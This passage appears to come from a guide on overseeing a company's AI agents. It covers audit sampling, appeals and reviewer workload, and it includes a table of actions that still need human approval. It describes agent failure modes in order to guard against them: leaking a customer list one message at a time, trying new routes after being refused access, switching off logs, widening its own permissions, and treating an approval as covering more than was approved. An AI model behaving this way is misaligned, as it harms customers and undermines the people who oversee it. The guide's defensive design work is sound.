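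The company can improve on this without adding staff. If 500 of the actions each day reach outside its own systems, it could choose half of its audit sample from those. Each would then have about a 10% chance of review instead of 1%. The other half should come from the remaining actions, because the company may be wrong about where the risk is.

Auditing single actions can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. An agent that sends a supplier 5,000 customer addresses one at a time may be leaking the whole customer list, even though each message on its own could be part of its job. Some of the audit time should therefore go to reading tasks from start to finish. At five minutes per action, a 20-step task would take up to 100 minutes, so the company could fit in perhaps one or two a day within the same 8.3 hours.

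Appeals help only if people know they can make them. The plan allows for 50 appeals a day, but if the company doesn't tell anyone that an agent made the decision, it may receive none and wrongly take that as a good sign. Messages from the agent should identify it as an AI system and give a way to reach a person. For people who never receive a message, such as the owner of a website the agent visits, the company needs a public contact address that staff check several times a day. As with content moderation, the share of appeals that succeed is not the agent's error rate.

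The 37.5 hours are also an average. A broken password service could trigger help requests from hundreds of agents within minutes, as the blackout did with Waymo's cars. If the agents can wait safely, the queue delays work but does little harm. If they are halfway through a job, the company needs spare reviewers or a way to undo the work.

### Actions that should still need approval

An approval prompt is worth keeping when a mistake would be serious and irreversible, and the reviewer has enough time and information to judge the action. Such actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, 80 of the company's 10,000 daily actions would be irreversible. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 6.7 hours, which fits within the time already set aside for referrals. Four reviewers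 would see 20 prompts each, well below the 50 after which the testers rarely refused anything.

| Action | What to require |
|---|---|
| Deleting data without a backup, sending money, writing to customers | Approval of the exact action, with the amount or the recipients shown |
| Changing a live system that other people depend on | Approval from someone who knows that system |
| Using a password or account that the task did not include | Stop and ask, even if the agent could continue |
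| Trying a new route after a website or system has refused access | Stop and ask |
| Starting a job that can't safely pause | Approval of the plan and of the way to undo it, before the first step |
| Turning off logs or monitoring, or widening the agent's own permissions | A block that no prompt can lift, so that a person has to make the change |

Claude Code puts sending secrets to outsiders in a category like the last one. The classifier never approves such an action, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The extra effort makes it much harder to agree by reflex.

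An approval should cover only what the person saw. If someone approves the deletion of three named files, the agent should not treat that as permission to delete a fourth. Some of the misses by Anthropic's classifier were mistakes of this kind, and tired people probably make them too. The approval prompt should list the exact files and whether a backup exists, because "clean up old files" doesn't specify which files will be deleted.

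The company can shorten the list as it gathers evidence. If auditors check 3,000 actions of one type and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 0.1%. That may be low enough to stop asking about small refunds, but not about deleting customer accounts. The company should restart the count after switching to a new model or giving the agent a new tool.
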